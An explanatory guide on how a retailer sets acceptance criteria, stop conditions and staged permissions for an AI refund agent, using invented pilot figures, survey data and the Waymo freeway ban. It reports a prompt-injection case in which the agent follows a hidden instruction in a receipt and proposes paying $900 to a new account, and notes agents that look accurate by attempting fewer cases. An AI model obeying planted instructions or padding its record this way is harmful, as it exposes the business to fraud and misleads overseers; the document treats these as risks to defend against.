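Huo and colleagues recommend acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance with rules. Each criterion should describe the agent's trajectory or its results over many runs. For example, "The agent checks the order record before proposing a payment in at least 99% of cases" is a usable criterion because a clerk can count the cases, whereas "The agent handles refunds well" is too vague to test. The first criterion also catches an agent that reaches the right amount by guessing.

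None of these guides supplies the numbers. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted standard for how much testing is enough, and the World Economic Forum leaves thresholds to each organisation. *The Integrator Advantage* schedules a go/no-go decision for days 86 to 90 of a first project and advises companies to scale up only if quality, governance and the effect on employees are "acceptable". A team that has worked on the agent for three months will probably be lenient in judging what is acceptable.

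The retailer can base its error limit on the monthly loss it can afford. Suppose 15,000 of its 20,000 monthly refunds are for $50 or less. If the agent got 5% of those wrong, the retailer would lose at most $37,500 a month. If it can afford that, 5% is a defensible limit for small refunds. If it can afford only $15,000, the limit should be 2%.

The measured error rate comes with a range, so the rule needs three branches. The retailer expands if the whole range lies below 5%, narrows if the whole range lies above it, and extends the pilot if the range includes 5%.

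Stop conditions work differently. A single event, such as a leaked address, is enough to halt the agent, because nobody should wait for a statistically convincing number of them. The rule also has to cover what happens after the halt, since a busy agent will eventually trigger any such condition. An agent that makes a severe error once in 10,000 cases has a 78% chance of making at least one in a month of 15,000 refunds. If the rule doesn't cover the restart, the retailer will have to improvise it under pressure from people who want the agent back.

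### One permission for each kind of task

The same agent can be good at one task and poor at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without human help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users.

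With equal numbers of coding and monitoring tasks, the average would be 52%, which doesn't describe the agents' performance on either. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to 68%, even though the agents performed no better on either type. A company that based permissions on the average would trust the agents too much with code and perhaps too little with monitoring.

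Whether a success rate is high enough also depends on how much harm the failures would do and whether anyone would catch them. Engineers can test faulty code before they release it, but a training run that fails overnight with nobody watching may waste a lot of expensive computing. A 79% success rate could therefore be too low for a task where nobody would notice the 21% of attempts that fail.

Decisions to grant or refuse permission also need a review date. OpenAI's estimate for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. If a team ruled out a task in the spring, its agent may have changed by the autumn.

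*The Integrator Advantage* offers a simple way to sort tasks.

| Decision | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Uncertain data, weak links between systems, or a need for human judgement | Summaries, drafts |
| Pilot | Frequent, measurable work across several systems, with approval possible | Offer preparation, reports on problem invoices |
| Automate | Stable standard cases, limited risk, working audit and escalation | Ticket routing, simple validation |
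| Avoid | High legal, financial, safety, employment or surveillance risk | Dismissals, autonomous payment |

The refund agent fits several rows because it could summarise complaints, propose large refunds for approval and settle small ones on its own. Settling small refunds looks like the "autonomous payment" in the bottom row, but the guide seems to leave room for it. Elsewhere it advises specifically against high-value payments, and its sample invoice agent may not release payments above a threshold.

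The guide's score for choosing what to pilot is less safe to rely on. A company rates each process from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as frequency, ease of checking and risk, with the risk rating reversed. A total of 38 or more out of 45 marks a strong candidate, but a process with the worst possible risk can still score 41 if it gets full marks on everything else. The guide presents the score as a way to start a conversation. The retailer should remove every process in the "avoid" row before adding up any scores.

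The refund pilot shows why the split matters. In these invented results, the agent proposed a decision in all 600 cases. The range runs from the 95% lower limit to the 95% upper limit on its error rate.

| Refund | Cases | Agent wrong | Clerk wrong | Range for the agent's error rate | Severe errors by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 450 | 9 (2.0%) | 14 (3.1%) | 1.0% to 3.5% | 0 |
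| Over $50 | 150 | 11 (7.3%) | 5 (3.3%) | 4% to 12% | 1 |
| All | 600 | 20 (3.3%) | 19 (3.2%) | 2.2% to 4.8% | 1 |

In the bottom row, the agent meets the 5% limit and does about as well as the clerks. A retailer deciding based on that row would let the agent pay large refunds, which it gets wrong more than twice as often as the clerks do.

The retailer has to choose the categories before it sees the results. If it tests enough categories afterwards, such as weekday refunds, shoes or customers in Ohio, some will pass by luck.

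### The clerks as a yardstick

An agent error rate of 2% is an improvement if the retailer's clerks get 3% of cases wrong. For a fair comparison, each clerk decides a case before seeing the agent's proposal. A senior clerk then judges both decisions without knowing which one the agent made.

Suppose the agent and the clerk were both wrong on one of the 450 small refunds, the agent alone was wrong on eight, and the clerk alone was wrong on 13. Chance could easily produce that gap of five, so the results don't prove the agent is better. They are consistent with an agent whose error rate is up to 0.9 percentage points higher than the clerk's. If the retailer decided in advance to accept an error rate up to one point higher, the agent passes.

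The agent and the clerks can have the same error rate but pose different risks. Clerks' mistakes tend to be scattered, while the agent's may come in groups, so the retailer should look at the worst day as well as the average one.

The decision should also account for the work that people still have to do. *The Integrator Advantage* warns that hidden correction time makes an agent look more productive than it is. An agent that saves three minutes on each of 450 refunds saves 1,350 minutes in total. If a clerk spends one minute checking each refund and 20 minutes fixing each of nine errors, the saving falls to 720 minutes.

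An agent can also earn a good record by attempting fewer cases. Zhao, Qian and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many cases a system attempted alongside how many it could have attempted. An agent that settles 200 easy refunds correctly and escalates the other 250 makes no errors, but the clerks still handle more than half the cases.

### When one failure outweighs a good average

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a far longer record than any pilot could produce. Regulators face the same kind of decision about its cars, although these are not language-model agents. In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways. That same month, Fortune reported on Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

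Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken corrective steps. When the problem recurred, the department called it an imminent hazard to public safety.

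The crash record could not have revealed this problem because, by Waymo's account, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Freeway work zones also make up a small part of all driving. If they accounted for one mile in 100,000, they would make up only 2,700 of the 270 million miles, and the cars could handle every one of those miles badly without much effect on the average.

The narrow ban seems right on balance, though there is a serious argument against it. If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, every passenger who now takes an ordinary taxi runs a higher risk, and the ban might cause more injuries than it prevents. But the danger in a work zone falls on road workers, who never chose to ride in a driverless car. The failure also returned after a fix, which suggests that Waymo had not fully understood it.

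California's DMV could keep its ban narrow because Waymo's permission was already divided. Only five of the company's 13 operating areas had freeway rides, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The order covered only California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere and kept driving on city streets. *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that testing with trained specialists would continue, which amounts to a return to a supervised stage. When something goes wrong, an organisation that has given an agent one broad permission has to withdraw all of it or none.

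The refund agent's severe error was of this kind. It read a hidden instruction in an attached receipt and proposed sending $900 to a new bank account. A clerk rejected the payment, but the error still counts, and no number of correct $20 refunds offsets it.

### Who signs

The World Economic Forum recommends that at least two people approve live operation. The deployment owner answers for the agent's results, and the risk owner accepts the risk and approves any later increase in authority. It also advises organisations to decide in advance what happens if the person who runs the agent day to day disagrees with the risk owner. *The Integrator Advantage*, aimed at smaller companies, leaves the decision to management, who should first consult the people responsible for the process, the systems and security. This is a weaker check if management itself wants the launch.

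Separate job titles don't guarantee independence. If the retailer's head of customer service has promised the board savings of $40,000 a month, neither she nor anyone who reports to her should decide alone. The financial controller is a better second signatory because he answers for losses to fraud and gains nothing from the launch.

He has the opposite bias, though. He will take the blame for a bad release and get no credit for a good one, so he might never stop asking for more evidence. Because the criteria are written down, she can't argue that 7% is close enough to 5%, and he can't demand another 30,000 cases from an agent that has met the limit.

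### Going back a stage

Permission should also be easy to reverse. Zhao, Qian and colleagues rank tests from least to most demanding: stored data, replay, sandbox, shadow mode and canary release. They argue that claims about an agent should never go beyond the most demanding test the agent has passed. They recommend returning an agent to shadow mode if it takes more actions that its evidence doesn't support, or if the coverage of the monitoring data changes, and keeping it there until replay and canary results justify promoting it again.

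The second trigger is easy to overlook because the agent itself hasn't changed. If the retailer's log stops recording which order the agent looked up, nobody can check the agent's error rate any more. The retailer then no longer has grounds for letting the agent pay, even though the error rate may be as low as ever.

Before any increase in authority, the survey has reviewers answer six questions, which for a refund agent come to these:

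- Which records support each of the agent's claims?
- Which tools can it call?
- Which of those tools change anything?
- How does it express doubt or decline a case?
- What confirms that a refund went through correctly, and what triggers a reversal?
- Which stage of testing supports the permission it would get?

A team that can't answer one of them has found its next task.

### What a change does to earlier evidence

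The pilot tests one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The World Economic Forum therefore recommends tying every result to a specific version, and it calls for a new approval when tools, authority or context change. Some of the pilot's evidence still applies after most changes.

| Change | What mostly still holds | What the retailer must measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The test cases and their correct answers, the clerks' own error rate, how the payment system behaves | Error rates, confidence cut-offs, response to hidden instructions |
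| New tool, such as access to delivery photos | Results for cases in which the agent doesn't use it | Cases in which it does, and new ways to attack it |
| Ceiling raised from $50 to $100 | Results for refunds up to $50 | Refunds between $50 and $100, and fraud, since the prize is larger |

A model that makes fewer errors overall can still make new ones. Suppose the old model gets 24 of 600 replayed cases wrong and the new one gets 18 wrong. If the old model got 12 of those 18 right, the retailer's clerks have not learned to look for those 12 errors. The retailer should read those 12 cases before it looks at the averages.

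Changing the model often takes weeks of extra engineering, which teams may underestimate because the change itself is often a single line of code. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working system. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the swap almost effortless. The retailer should budget for that work and keep the old model available in the meantime.

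Zhao, Qian and colleagues point out that the tools around a model can change while its name stays the same. A nightly replay of a small set of refund cases with known answers would catch many such unannounced changes within a day. Not every edit needs a new pilot, and the nightly replay is probably enough for a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions.

### What organisations say they do

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares two VentureBeat surveys on how far organisations let agents work without human approval. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 75% in July said their organisation allowed some changes to live systems based on automated test results alone or was building towards it. That fell to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

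The 56% includes both the 32% who already allowed such changes, for particular low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% who only hoped to allow them within a year. The question was about code and system changes, so the answers provide little evidence about payments.

August's survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations with autonomous agents. In a random sample of about 118 people, a figure of 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points. If July's group was similar in size, the margin on the 19-point fall would be about 12 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall.

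However, each survey drew on a separate group of readers and panel members who chose to take part, so differences between the groups might explain the fall. A larger share of August's group had the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but that doesn't explain it, because the figure also dropped among those people, from 88% to 61%.

Earlier surveys in the series are another reason for caution. In one that Machine Learning Times republished, two thirds of respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations that fully trust automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, while the share that had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail a customer stayed the same. Companies seldom change their minds this quickly, so the surveys are weak evidence of a retreat from unreviewed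 changes. They are still decent evidence that many organisations allow or plan some.

The August result that matters more for a pilot is that 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass internal tests and then fail customers in the past year. This experience is common, so a release needs stop conditions even when it has met every criterion. The 61% is not a failure rate, however, because a company with 50 releases has more chances to fail than a company with two.

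### What waiting costs

Waiting for more evidence has downsides. In the meantime, the retailer keeps paying clerks for work the agent could do, and the clerks' mistakes keep affecting customers. In Utah, the people waiting include patients without a regular doctor.

The retailer can compare the two costs roughly. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is not good enough, *W* the benefit it loses by waiting a month when the agent is good, and *L* the loss from releasing a bad agent before someone notices and halts it. Releasing now is the better bet if *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means

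*p* < *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*).

| | Small refunds | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost by waiting a month (*W*) | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss from a wrong release (*L*) | $40,000 | $500,000 |
| Release if the chance of a bad agent is below | 43% | 2% |

The figures assume a saving of $2 a case. The retailer could release the agent for small refunds even with considerable doubts, because the ceiling limits the loss. For large refunds, the retailer would have to be 98% sure, and it is far less sure than that after the agent made 11 errors in 150 cases and was tricked once.

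Waiting is worthwhile only if the extra month could change the decision. The formula leaves out harm to other people, such as a leaked address, so the retailer must block the agent's access to other customers' data whatever the result.

### The retailer's rule and its decision

The retailer wrote the first two columns of this table before the pilot began and filled in the others afterwards.

| Criterion | Rule | Up to $50 | Over $50 |
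|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | Expand if the whole range is below 5%, extend if it includes 5%, narrow if it is all above | 1.0% to 3.5%: expand | 4% to 12%: extend |
| Comparison with clerks | At most one point worse, allowing for chance | At most 0.9 points worse: met | Four points worse so far: not met |
| Severe errors | None, even if a clerk stopped it | None: met | One: not met |
| Fairness | At most 2 of 200 decisions change when staff reword the request in clumsy English | One: met | Two: met |

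The rest of the page covers what happens after release:

- **Hard limits.** The payment program refuses any unreviewed refund above $50 and any second refund on the same order. The agent cannot open other customers' records.
- **Next stage.** The agent pays 10% of small refunds without prior approval for four weeks, then all of them if it still meets the criteria.
- **Stop at once.** Any breach of a hard limit, any payment prompted by a hidden instruction, or more than $2,500 paid out in a day during the 10% stage.
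- **Back to the supervised phase.** Six or more wrong refunds in a weekly random sample of 100. If the agent's true error rate is 2%, this will be a false alarm about one week in 65.
- **Back to shadow mode.** Any gap in the log.
- **Changes.** A new model, a new tool or a higher ceiling means new tests and new signatures.
- **Signatures.** The head of customer service and the financial controller must both agree. If they don't, clerks keep approving every refund.

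The decision is to expand for small refunds and keep a clerk's approval for every large one.

The $900 proposal complicates the decision about small claims, because the same agent reads their attachments and a thief who can't get $900 once may try for $50 many times. The retailer therefore sends every claim with an attachment to a clerk until it has fixed the weakness and tested the fix on many varied attacks, not only on the receipt that exposed it. Suppose this removes 30 of the 450 small claims. Even if all nine errors were among the other 420, the upper limit on the error rate would stay below 4%.

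Collecting more cases of large refunds would waste time. If the agent keeps making mistakes at the same rate, another 500 cases would push the whole range above 5% and confirm that the agent isn't good enough. The retailer should find out why the agent gets large refunds wrong, change it, and start a new count. Until then, the agent prepares each large refund and a clerk decides whether to approve it. The retailer also keeps enough clerks to take over small refunds the same day if needed.
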